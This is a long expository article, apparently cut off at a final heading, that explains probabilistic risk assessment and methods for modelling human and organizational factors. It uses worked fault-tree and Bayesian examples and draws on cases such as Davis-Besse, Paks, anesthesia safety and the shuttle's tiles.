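# Organizational and Human Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment, from Process Safety to AI

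## Risk assessment and the organization behind the accident

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will fail disastrously. Because past disasters are usually too few to give an answer, analysts break the accident into smaller events that leave records, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that a technician forgets to reopen. They give each event a probability and combine the probabilities. Engineers also call the method quantitative risk analysis or probabilistic safety assessment. It took shape in nuclear power and aerospace, and the chemical industry later adopted it. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to also account for the training, staffing and priorities of the organization that runs the system. The method's use for AI is recent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists PRA among the research traditions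 that now contribute to estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

### A small fault tree

A hypothetical emergency cooling system has two pumps, A and B, either of which can supply enough water alone, and one valve through which all the water must pass. The top event, which is the accident under analysis, is "no cooling when the plant needs it". Three basic events can contribute to it: pump A fails (probability 0.02), pump B fails (0.02), and the valve is closed because a technician forgot to reopen it after a test (0.003).

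A fault tree joins these events with logic gates. The pumps meet at an AND gate, since both must fail before the water stops. The result of that gate and the closed valve meet at an OR gate, since either is enough. If the three basic events are independent, an AND gate multiplies probabilities and an OR gate adds them, less the overlap:

P(no cooling) = 0.003 + (0.02 × 0.02) − (0.003 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.0034

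A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient to cause the top event and contains no unnecessary events. The two in this tree are the closed valve alone and the failure of both pumps. The valve contributes 0.003 of the top event's 0.0034 probability, so a second check of the valve would reduce the risk a great deal, while a third pump would barely change it. If the plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.0034 per year, or about once in 2,900 years.

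In 1953, a statistician at General Electric proposed calculating the probability of a reactor disaster from chains of small malfunctions, but the company concluded within eight months that it could not do so realistically. In *WASH-1400*, Bartel (2016) attributes the later success partly to fault trees, which nuclear firms adopted from the Minuteman missile program. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full-scope PRA, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. More than 50 contractors and government staff worked on it under Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine. Besides fault trees, they used event trees, which start from an initiating event such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system succeeds or fails.

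After a review group reported in September 1978, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study's standing recovered because it had identified weaknesses that later led to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

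### A small Bayesian network

The 0.003 for the closed valve is a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a task on one attempt. In the fault tree it is a bare number, although a technician's memory presumably depends on training and on how much else there is to do that day. A Bayesian network is one of several ways to write such dependence down. It is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows, in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it (its parents). Here the parents are training and workload, and the child is the valve. Suppose that training is inadequate with probability 0.2 and that workload is heavy with probability 0.25, independently of each other. The child then needs a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' states:

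| Training | Workload | Chance of this combination | Chance that the valve stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Normal | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Adequate | Heavy | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Inadequate | Normal | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Inadequate | Heavy | 0.05 | 0.024 |

Strictly, only the last column belongs to the table, since the third follows from the parents. Reasoning forward, from causes to effect, means multiplying across each row and adding the products. This gives 0.0006 + 0.0006 + 0.0006 + 0.0012 = 0.003, the same number as in the fault tree.

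The same table can be used to reason from effect to cause. Suppose an inspector finds the valve closed. The two rows with inadequate training contribute 0.0006 + 0.0012 = 0.0018 of the total probability of 0.003, so the probability that training was inadequate rises from 0.2 to 0.0018 / 0.003 = 0.6. A plain fault tree doesn't include this step. Jackson and colleagues consider it one of the technique's two main attractions, because an analyst can revise an estimate as data from tests and incidents come in. The drawback is that the table doubles in size with each additional two-state parent.

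### When safeguards share an organization

Multiplying 0.02 × 0.02 assumes that the pumps fail independently, but the same people maintain both. Suppose that maintenance is poor with probability 0.1, and that each pump fails with probability 0.11 under poor maintenance and 0.01 under good maintenance. The average for a single pump is still 0.02, so a record of individual pump failures would look the same as before. The probability that both fail is now (0.1 × 0.11²) + (0.9 × 0.01²) = 0.0013, more than three times the 0.0004 in the fault tree.

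Maintenance is here a common cause, a single condition that makes several safeguards more likely to fail together. At one unit in 1999, all four emergency diesel generators were briefly out of action because a switch on each was in the wrong position. Ghosh and Apostolakis, in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2005), describe this case and one that is harder to model, in which confused priorities at a plant disabled a start-up boiler and a steam dump valve. PRAs often include a common-cause term for identical components, but they typically have none for parts as different as a boiler and a valve, whose only link may be that the same organization owns them.

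### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was found to have come close to a serious accident in a way that the regulator's risk calculation had left out. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten a pineapple-sized hole through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. Workers found the hole by chance while repairing a nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

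The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists the signs of it. Staff had to clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed to before 1998. FirstEnergy, the operator, made the cleaning a routine task. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged repeatedly, partly with rust. NRC inspectors knew of much of this but did not see what it meant, and the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout these years.

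In late 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC had to decide whether Davis-Besse could run for seven more weeks before an inspection. According to GAO, NRC staff estimated the frequency of a nozzle breaking loose at 2 × 10⁻² a year and the chance that core damage would follow at 2.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives a core damage frequency of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 18,500. GAO's consultants objected that the calculation ignored corrosion and included no uncertainty analysis. They thought the uncertainty was large enough to make the figure of questionable value. The NRC (2004) disputed the figure and put its estimate in the millionths per year.

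The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) later included the hole in its risk calculation and found that the plant's condition had added 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, to the probability of core damage over the year before the discovery. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate because it also includes two other faults that had been present since the plant was built. Loose debris and unsuitable coatings could have blocked the sump from which the emergency pumps draw water after a leak, and the high-pressure pumps could not handle debris in that water. If leaks had been as rare as in a normal plant, the pump fault would have added only a few millionths to the risk, and the sump fault between a few millionths and a few hundred-thousandths. Both faults mattered far more once the vessel head was likely to fail.

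*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry considered the sequence that later occurred at the plant, in which a nozzle leak goes unnoticed and corrodes the reactor vessel head. The industry judged it unlikely because someone would detect the leak first, and the NRC agreed. That judgment depended on people looking for leaks and acting on what they saw. The plant's own investigators listed an inadequate focus on safety as the first root cause. They added that the plant's program for correcting faults treated symptoms, and that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

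Such lists warrant some caution because the investigators already knew the outcome, and other plants may well have had similar bonuses and a sound vessel head. Davis-Besse is good evidence that an organization can invalidate an assumption on which a PRA rests, but one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Errors that wait

The NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, published in March 2002, covers a larger set of cases. Analysts at a national laboratory in Idaho examined 48 events at US plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997, and found human error among the root causes of 37. They counted 270 separate errors in those 37. Half of the events involved five or more errors.

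The team started from events with a calculated core damage probability of at least 1 in 100,000, then picked those in which human performance already seemed important. The figure of 37 out of 48 is therefore not the share of nuclear incidents that people cause. It also leaves out what people did right, although operating crews brought every one of the events to a safe end.

Latent errors outnumbered active errors by four to one. Latent errors are made before an event and stay hidden until it happens, while active errors are made in setting off an event or responding to it. Almost all the design and maintenance errors were latent, compared with 43% of those in operations. In 41% of the events, there were signs that the plant had failed to respond to bad trends, industry notices or known design problems. The psychologist James Reason compares such a system to slices of Swiss cheese, in which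 the holes are latent weaknesses and an accident happens only when they line up. A latent failure can therefore remain in one or more cut sets for years while the plant runs normally.

Ghosh and Apostolakis infer that latent organizational weaknesses contributed to all of these events. This inference goes beyond the count, because "latent" describes when an error takes effect, and one engineer's mistake on a drawing can be as latent as a neglected training program. The inference is strongest for errors that people could have caught but didn't, such as the ignored notices.

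### Safety culture and safety climate

What went wrong at Davis-Besse is usually called a failure of safety culture, the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much priority an organization gives to safety. INSAG-4, a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the standard nuclear definition of safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants.

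This definition is awkward to build a model on because it defines safety culture by its success. If a safety issue received too little attention, the culture was deficient by definition, so an investigator who finds a neglected leak learns nothing more by adding that the culture was weak. To be useful in a risk estimate, safety culture must be measured before the accident. The usual measure is safety climate, which is what employees say in surveys about the priority given to safety. However, their answers may differ from what they do about a leaking nozzle.

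### Two readings of a probability

The invented figure of 0.1 for poor maintenance can express two kinds of uncertainty, which *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) illustrates with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a 1/6 chance and only the next throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are unknown. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the guesser's lack of knowledge.

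On the first reading, a probability is a property of the plant. The 0.1 is the share of time, or of similar plants, with poor maintenance, and the pump figures are failure frequencies that someone could measure by observing enough plants. An organizational node stands for a condition that makes equipment fail more or less often. Ghosh and Apostolakis report a proposal of this kind from the Swedish nuclear regulator, that the same hardware will have a higher average failure rate at a plant with a poor safety culture. If this causal hypothesis holds, improving the culture makes the plant safer.

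On the second reading, the probability expresses what the analyst knows. Maintenance at this plant is either good or poor, and the analyst assigns a probability of 0.1 to its being poor. The node now serves as evidence, so a bad audit moves the estimate for a double pump failure from 0.0013 toward 0.0121, even though nothing in the plant has changed. Evidence need not be a cause. Untidy workshops may be a fair sign of poor maintenance, but tidying them would not make the pumps more likely to start.

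The two readings are easy to confuse because their arithmetic is the same. But if maintenance is a lasting trait, no plant has the average probability of 0.0013. Nine plants in ten lose both pumps once in 10,000 demands, and the tenth loses them about once in 80. The average is the right figure for a single demand when the analyst cannot tell the plants apart, but it understates how often the tenth plant will lose both pumps over the years.

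At Davis-Besse, the steel had been wearing away for years, but the estimated risk of a large reactor coolant leak changed only after someone saw the hole. The NRC's standard figure for such a leak was 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Its estimate for the plant as it stood in the year before the discovery was 0.03, about 6,000 times higher. Even that estimate reflects both the plant's condition and the analysts' uncertainty about it, because nobody knew how large the cavity had been a year earlier and the analysts asked experts for a range.

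The distinction also determines what an organizational node should add to an existing PRA. Failure rates taken from operating records already include the effects of ordinary management, good and bad. A node that describes the plant must therefore raise or lower a rate according to how the plant's organization compares with those in the records, or it will count the usual lapses twice. A node that describes the analyst's knowledge should usually narrow the range of the estimate as well as shift it, because an analyst who has learned how a plant does its maintenance is less uncertain.

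## Operator error and management quality in nuclear and offshore structural models

The closed valve in the fault tree had a human error probability of 0.003, and the small Bayesian network showed how training and workload could affect such a probability. Nuclear analysts rarely have enough records to estimate the error probability for each combination of training and workload. They usually start with a general error rate for a type of task and adjust it for conditions at the plant. Methods for including management quality came later, and some use the same calculation.

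### Multiplying an error rate

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is among the simplest of these methods. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, divides tasks into diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and what to do, and action, such as turning a valve. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating carries a multiplier:

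human error probability = nominal probability × product of the eight multipliers

In SPAR-H, fitness for duty covers fatigue, illness and distraction. Work processes covers planning, communication, management support and safety culture, so a single multiplier represents most organizational factors.

| Factor and rating | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty: degraded | 5 | 5 |
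| Fitness for duty: nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Work processes: poor | 2 | 5 |
| Work processes: nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Work processes: good | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For example, a tired technician at a plant with poor work processes might have to work out that a cooling valve is closed and then open it. If everything else is nominal, the diagnosis fails with probability 0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.1 and the action with probability 0.001 × 5 × 5 = 0.025. SPAR-H adds the two for a total failure probability of 0.125. For a rested technician at an ordinary plant, the total is 0.011.

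Multiplication breaks down when many things are wrong at once. With extreme stress (5) and little experience (10) as well, the multipliers for diagnosis come to 500 and the "probability" to 5. When three or more factors are adverse, the analyst therefore uses a correction, in which N is the nominal probability and C the product of the multipliers:

human error probability = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

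This gives 5 / 5.99 = 0.83. The correction multiplies the odds of an error, rather than its probability, by 500. The nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 500 to 99, which is a probability of 0.83.

Industry and regulators use SPAR-H widely, but its manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers come from. Boring and Blackman, of the Idaho National Laboratory, wrote a paper to explain their origin. Analysts also have not settled whether the factors should be multiplied. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method based on the framework in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021), mostly adds their effects. With addition, multipliers of 5 and 2 would combine to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 instead of 10, and the four adverse ones above to 19 instead of 500. The NRC has since paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review the technical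 basis for adding the effects.

SPAR-H also allows for one error making the next more likely. If the analyst assigns low dependence between two errors, the probability P of the later one rises to (1 + 19P)/20. For high dependence, it rises to (1 + P)/2. The technician's error probability of 0.025 would become 0.07 with low dependence or 0.51 with high dependence. The level depends on factors such as whether the same crew makes both errors and how close together they are in time. Errors by different crews months apart are assigned low dependence at most, even if one manager's decision contributed to both.

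### Turning ratings into a probability

The Success Likelihood Index is more flexible, because experts choose the factors for each task. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) developed the technique for the NRC in *SLIM-MAUD*. The judges rate how far each factor helps or hinders the task (r) and give each factor a weight for its importance (w). The index is the weighted sum:

SLI = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

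*Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM-Based Approach* converts the SLI to a probability using log₁₀(success rate) = a × SLI + b. Two tasks with known error rates are enough to determine the constants a and b.

Suppose the judges give training a weight of 0.5, procedures 0.3 and freedom from time pressure 0.2. For a hypothetical task, they rate the three at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the index is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.60. This is halfway between the indexes of two reference tasks, 0.9 and 0.3, which have known error probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate and gives the hypothetical task an error probability of 0.052. Many later users use the logarithm of the error probability instead. With the same judgments, that gives 0.01, about a fifth as large, although no expert was asked which curve to use.

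The method also assumes that judges can keep a factor's weight separate from its rating, which is difficult. Someone who has just seen confusing procedures may well give them a low rating and also decide that procedures matter a great deal. Researchers have compared several human reliability methods with the performance of crews in simulators, but these tests cover operators' errors and not the management behind them.

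### The omega factor

The most compact way to add management is to divide a component's failure rate, λ, into two parts. The inherent part, λ_I, is what even a well-run plant would experience, and the organizational part, λ_O, is the rest. The omega factor, ω, is the ratio between them:

λ = λ_I + λ_O = λ_I × (1 + ω), where ω = λ_O / λ_I

The analyst starts with failure reports sorted by cause or, if there are none, an estimate of the probability that organizational factors will adversely influence a worker. From either, the analyst calculates a new failure rate for each component and enters it in the existing fault tree without redrawing the tree. Other inputs, such as the average length of a maintenance job, can be divided in the same way.

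Ghosh and Apostolakis report that the method's developers reviewed ten years of event reports on containment spray pumps at several plants and attributed 75% of the events to organizational factors such as weak procedures or training. This share makes ω equal to 3.

The 75% does not measure the share of failures that good management would prevent. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix to a review of a shipping risk study in Alaska, criticizes a similar figure, the "80–20 rule" that human error accounts for 80% of risk and technical failure for the rest. An analyst who traces a failure back far enough will nearly always reach a human decision, so the percentage depends on where the analyst stops. It also varies from system to system. A maintenance error may be counted twice, as a human error and as the technical failure it caused.

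Double counting is also a danger with the omega factor, since it adjusts failure rates taken from operating records. Suppose the records give a pump a failure probability of 0.02 per demand and ω averages 3. The inherent part is then 0.005. A plant with an ω of 1 would have a failure probability of 0.01, and one with an ω of 9 would have 0.05. The second plant is five times as likely to have a single pump fail, but 25 times as likely to have two pumps fail (0.0025 against 0.0001). An estimate of double failures therefore needs to include how much ω varies from plant to plant, which an average over the spray pump reports does not show.

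### Organizational common cause

An organizational common cause can join a pump to a valve, or a valve to an alarm, as easily as it joins two identical pumps. If m stands for the possible conditions of the organization, and A and B fail independently once that condition is fixed, then

P(A and B) = Σ P(m) × P(A | m) × P(B | m) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two failure probabilities rise and fall together as the organization's condition changes. For the two pumps with shared maintenance, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.11 − 0.01)² = 0.0009. This is the difference between the 0.0013 probability that both pumps fail, found earlier, and the 0.0004 probability if they were independent.

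The effect grows with redundancy. If a third pump is added and the three fail independently, the probability that all fail is 0.02³ = 0.000008, so the new pump makes total pump failure 50 times less likely. With common maintenance, the probability is (0.1 × 0.11³) + (0.9 × 0.01³) = 0.000134, so the new pump makes total failure only about ten times less likely. A shared organizational cause has no such effect where one event is enough for an accident, because no other failure has to occur with it. The closed valve was such an event and dominated the small fault tree, so the common cause raises the probability of the top event only from 0.0034 to 0.0043.

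In April 2003, staff at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary were cleaning fuel in a tank outside the reactor when inadequate cooling let the water boil. Thirty fuel elements were severely damaged. According to Ghosh and Apostolakis, the plant had allowed only a few months to design, build and test the cleaning system. Its pump was too small, it had no effective alarm, and the crew had inadequate instructions for restoring cooling. The safety analysis showed that water could boil nine minutes after a loss of cooling, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had challenged the design. A fault tree would list the pump, the alarm and the crew's response as separate basic events, although the rushed schedule probably weakened all three.

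### Linking events through work processes

The Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM) is an attempt to find these links systematically. Nuclear plants are bureaucracies in which most jobs follow a fixed sequence: staff prioritize, plan and schedule the job, carry it out, return the equipment to its normal state and document the work. *The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) uses these sequences to recalculate the probabilities of minimal cut sets.

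The analyst starts with the cut sets of an existing PRA and gives each basic event four labels: the work process involved, the kind of failure, the unit that does the work (such as electrical maintenance) and the component. For each label, a table gives the correlation between any two events. Events in the same work process have a correlation of 1 on that label, and events in different ones have 0. For the kind of failure, the values are:

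| Pair of basic events | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two human actions of the same kind | 1.0 |
| Two human actions of different kinds | 0.5 |
| Two hardware failures of the same kind, or one human action and one hardware failure | 0.1 |
| Two hardware failures of different kinds | 0.01 |

In 1995, workers at a boiling water reactor disconnected the motors of both core spray pumps for a leak test and did not reconnect them properly, and nobody noticed for a week. Both errors were failures to restore equipment after a test, and both arose from the same job, so they would be fully correlated by error type and by job.

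Experts also weight the organizational factors, such as communication or technical knowledge, according to their importance for each kind of failure. The Success Likelihood Index then serves to calculate the probability of one event given that the other has happened. For a cut set of two events, the frequency becomes

frequency of the initiating event × P(first event) × P(second event | first event)

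Adding up the revised cut sets gives a new core damage frequency, which was twice the original in a case study based on preliminary estimates.

This doubling results from the assumed correlations, which are round numbers the analysts assigned, not values derived from a count of paired failures. The case study is good evidence that a plausible amount of dependence would matter, but it does not measure how much dependence the plant had. The work-process label would also miss any link between the failures at Paks, because design, daily operation and emergency recovery are different work processes.

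### A hierarchy of influences

MACHINE, the Model of Accident Causation using Hierarchical Influence Network, omits the pairwise correlations. David Embrey, who also co-wrote the SLIM-MAUD report, described it in 1992. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe its use for major rail accidents. Company policies are at the bottom of the hierarchy and influence working conditions such as training and supervision. These conditions influence the errors and failures that lead directly to an accident. Experts supply the probability of each condition given the policies, and of each error given the conditions.

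A hypothetical railway illustrates the calculation. Under a poor staffing policy, training is inadequate with probability 0.6 and supervision with probability 0.5. Under a good policy, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Supervision | Chance under poor policy | Chance under good policy | Yearly chance that a driver passes a red signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Inadequate | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
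| Inadequate | Adequate | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.0030 |
| Adequate | Inadequate | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.0020 |
| Adequate | Adequate | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.0005 |

Multiplying across the rows and adding gives an error probability of 0.0044 under the poor policy and 0.0012 under the good one. If the assessors think there is a 30% chance that the policy is poor, their estimate is 0.0021, and ensuring a good policy would cut it by almost half.

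The hierarchy also accounts for the common cause of inadequate training and supervision without a separate correction. Training is inadequate 25% of the time on average and supervision 29%, so both would be inadequate about 7% of the time if they were independent. Because one policy influences both, they are both inadequate 10% of the time.

The weakness is the number of judgments required. This small case needs nine: one for the policy, two each for training and supervision, and four for the error. If the error had six two-state influences, its table alone would need 64. Few experts have seen enough drivers with bad training and good supervision to fill in even one row of such a table from experience.

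### System, actions and management

SAM (System-Action-Management) starts at the other end, with the physical system. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, begin with an ordinary PRA, then add the decisions and actions that affect its events, and only then the management factors that affect those actions. If a stands for the possible actions and m for a management policy,

P(accident | m) = Σ P(accident | a) × P(a | m)

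The National Academies apply the structure to a tanker that loses propulsion. At the system level, the analyst estimates the probabilities that the crew can control the drift, the ship runs aground, the hull breaks open and a given amount of oil escapes. These probabilities depend on the ship's location, its speed and the weather. At the action level, maintenance quality changes the probability of losing propulsion, and the skill of the captain and crew changes the probabilities of controlling the drift and running aground. At the management level, time and budget limits influence maintenance, and personnel policy influences skill. The output is a probability for each size of spill under each policy.

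Because the analyst works backward from the accident, the model includes only the management weaknesses that change an action in some accident sequence, however many others the company has. The formula also relies on the strong assumption that management affects the accident only through the listed actions. If a tight budget also means an older engine, the analyst must add that path separately.

The hardest term to estimate is P(a | m), the chance of an action under a given policy. Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three alternative models of how people form an intention. In the rational model, people choose the option with the best expected result for them. Under bounded rationality, their search for options is limited and they may settle for one that seems good enough. In the rule-based model, they apply a rule that appears to fit the situation. A fourth model covers whether they succeed in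 doing what they intended.

Which preventive measure is likely to work depends on which of these models fits the worker's behavior. If a mechanic skips an inspection because a bonus depends on finishing early, changing the bonus should help, but if the mechanic is following a bad rule, a new bonus will do little and a better procedure may solve the problem. Murphy and Paté-Cornell illustrate the framework with a hypothetical case of transporting hazardous materials, so they show how to make such a calculation but don't test one against real behavior.

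### Offshore platforms

Paté-Cornell had already applied this way of thinking to jacket-type offshore platforms, whose frames of welded steel tubes stand on the seabed. A PRA of a structure usually assumes that engineers designed it to the required standard and that builders followed the design. The structure then fails mainly when a load, such as an exceptional wave, exceeds what the design allowed for. Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, dropped this assumption and added errors in design, construction and operation. In their model, only about 5% of the probability of failure came from loads much higher than the design allowed for.

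Thicker steel helps against large waves, but an engineer who has misjudged the forces on a joint may put the extra steel in the wrong place. A design review can find that mistake. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990), Paté-Cornell estimated that better design review would cost about a hundredth as much as adding enough steel to get the same gain in reliability.

Paté-Cornell described such estimates as coarse. They depend on how often designers make serious errors and how often reviewers catch them, and neither is fully recorded, because an uncaught error may do no harm for decades. But the cost difference is so large that the recommendation would hold even if the estimates were badly wrong. If reviewers were only a tenth as effective per dollar as Paté-Cornell thought, review would still be about ten times cheaper than steel.

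The 5% figure is less robust because it depends on what counts as an error. The National Academies give the example of a platform designed for the largest wave expected in 500 years and toppled by a 1,000-year wave. One analyst might call that bad luck, and another might say the designers left too small a margin. Both views are defensible, because there is about a 10% chance that a platform will meet a wave at or above the 500-year level during a 50-year life.

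### Anesthesia

The anesthesia study applied the same three levels to a system whose main component is a person. Paté-Cornell recounts that severe accidents, meaning death or brain damage, occur in about 1 in 10,000 operations. The model covered patients having otherwise safe surgery, such as a knee operation. Its initiating events included a disconnected oxygen tube, a breathing tube placed in the stomach by mistake and a serious allergic reaction.

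The patient then deteriorates while the anesthesia team notices the problem, works out the cause and corrects it. The researchers modeled both the deterioration and the response as processes over time, in which the anesthesiologist's competence and alertness affect how long each step takes. Hospital policies on training, supervision and hours change how likely the anesthesiologist is to be competent and alert. Some of the data came from a hospital in Adelaide, Australia. The researchers relied on anesthesiologists, surgeons and nurses to describe how accidents unfold.

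| Measure | Estimated reduction in risk | Severe accidents avoided per 100,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Recertifying practitioners | 23–29% | 2.3–2.9 |
| Regular simulator training | 16% | 1.6 |
| Better supervision of residents | 14% | 1.4 |
| Limiting time on duty | 6% | 0.6 |

The last column applies the percentages to the overall rate of 10 severe accidents per 100,000 operations. The measures overlap, so the percentages should not be added.

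The study began as an investigation of drug and alcohol abuse, which turned out to contribute little to patients' risk. Distraction and gaps in competence among ordinary practitioners contributed much more. This ranking is probably the most reliable result, since it follows largely from how common each problem is. The exact percentages are less certain. The estimated 16% fall from simulator training, for example, assumes that experienced practitioners learn the procedures they had forgotten or never met. A direct test would be impractical because detecting a 16% fall in so rare an event by the usual statistical standards would require more than five million operations with the training and as many without it.

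### The shuttle's tiles

About 25,000 black tiles, glued on over felt pads, protected the space shuttle's aluminum skin from the heat of reentry. Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck divided the surface into zones by how hot each became, how much debris hit it, how likely the loss of one tile was to cause the loss of its neighbors, and how vital the equipment underneath was. They estimated that tile failure would cause the loss of the shuttle on about 1 mission in 1,000, a tenth of the total risk of about 1 in 100.

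The study gave managers a map of the tiles that mattered most, which the maintenance team at Kennedy Space Center used. A tile over a vital system in a zone with much debris deserves more inspection time than one over an empty space, even if both are equally likely to come off. The study also considered organizational changes, such as loosening the maintenance schedule between flights, testing the most critical tiles by hand and attaching the insulation on the external fuel tank more securely. NASA made some of these changes but not the one to the tank insulation.

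In 2003 a piece of the tank's insulation broke off and hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, which was lost with its crew. The accident supports the concern raised in the tile study about debris from the tank, but it does not confirm the figure of 1 in 1,000, because the insulation struck a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing and the study did not cover such panels. Before the accident, a reviewer had rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which the reviewer meant missions lost because of tiles. No mission had been lost that way, and requiring such losses would make it impossible to estimate the risk of any disaster before it happened.

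### Why nuclear analysts left management out

By 2005, Ghosh and Apostolakis had no doubt that organizations affect nuclear safety, but they found no agreement on how to include them in a PRA. Few analysts used the proposed methods in practice. Part of the difficulty is that organizations change faster than equipment. Managers leave, companies reorganize, and vigilance tends to rise after an incident and then decline until the next one, so a model that is accurate this year may be wrong next year. Latent weaknesses may also be hard to detect.

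The biggest obstacle was a lack of data. The Electric Power Research Institute, the US industry's research body, sponsored a model that linked eight plant processes, including work management and training, to risk over time. The model reproduced the relationships that experts already assumed, but its developers could do little to verify it because plants did not collect the necessary measurements. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007) wrote in a doctoral thesis that without agreed principles, "all models look equally good, or equally poor". Neither the omega factor nor WPAM had a record of successful predictions to help a plant choose between them.

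Regulators also used inspections to address management problems without estimating a probability. The NRC's inspectors look at human performance, whether staff feel free to raise concerns, and how well a plant finds and fixes problems. Before Davis-Besse could restart, its operator had to show the NRC that its performance in these areas was adequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of experts to review a plant's operations or safety culture on request. An inspector can order a plant to repair a neglected program without knowing how much the neglect raised the core damage frequency. But the inspector's findings then never reach the PRA, which the plant and the NRC may use to decide whether a repair can wait.

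In October 2024, organizational modeling for nuclear plants was still a research project. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2024), run by the US Department of Energy, reported progress on a model that represents a plant as nested feedback loops. Outer loops, such as company policy, set the conditions for the inner ones, and the inner loops send information back. Human reliability methods have developed slowly even with the regulator's support. In November 2006, the NRC's commissioners gave the instruction that led to the IDHEAS framework, which Xing and colleagues published in May 2021. At that pace, a model still under development in late 2024 is unlikely to be a routine part of nuclear PRA by the end of 2026.

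## From audit scores to leak probabilities in process safety

Nuclear analysts had too few core damage accidents to estimate their frequency by counting them. On oil platforms and in chemical plants, the event analysts most often model is a leak of oil, gas or another hazardous substance, which is common enough to have a measurable average frequency. Most leaks do little harm, but some become disasters. *Maintenance of petroleum process plant systems as a source of major accidents?* (2016) traces the start of the Piper Alpha disaster to maintenance on a pressure safety valve. The average leak frequency doesn't show how much better or worse a particular plant is because of the way its owner runs it. Researchers in the Netherlands and Norway have tried to estimate that difference from audits and surveys.

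### Management as a supplier of barriers

I-Risk, a European project that ended in 1999, began with ordinary event trees and fault trees for a chemical plant. It linked management to ten quantities that the trees already needed, such as the failure rate of a component, the time between tests and the chance of an error during repair, rather than adding management as a new event. For example, a safety valve that fails at a rate λ and is tested every T years is out of action about λT/2 of the time. With one failure in 50 years and yearly tests, that is 1% of the time. If the plant lets the tests slip to every two years, it rises to 2%.

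Eight "delivery systems", such as training, staffing and procedures, supply what these tasks need. *Safety Management and Risk Modelling in Aviation* (Lin, 2011) reproduces the weights I-Risk gave them. For the time between tests, resolving conflicts between safety and other goals has 28% of the weight, commitment to safety has 24% and competence has none. For the frequency of initiating events, procedures have 40%. These weights are shares of management's influence on a quantity and don't show how large that influence is. To find its size, assessors would have had to link hundreds of management tasks to the ten quantities, and the project ended before they had a practical way to do so.

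ARAMIS, a later European project, replaced the ten quantities with safety barriers. A barrier is equipment or a human action that stops an accident from developing or limits its effects. A wall around a tank needs little more than inspection, while an operator who must shut down a process after an alarm needs training and enough colleagues on the shift. Auditors use a five-point scale to rate the steps a company takes to provide such things. According to Lin, the audit worked well in trials, but its effect on the level of risk was still unsettled when the project ended.

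The simplest way to use such an audit is to multiply the probability that a barrier fails when needed by a management factor. Markert, Duijm and Thommesen (2013) object in *Modelling of Safety Barriers Including Human and Organisational Factors* that adjusting each barrier separately misses common causes of failure. In their example, the probability that two barriers both fail is 0.005 if they are independent. When both depend on the same process for supplying procedures, it rises by about 5%, to 0.005244. The rise is small partly because faulty procedures account for only 15% of the first barrier's failures. Markert and colleagues expect a larger effect when the barriers also share training and other management processes.

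### Adjusting the industry average

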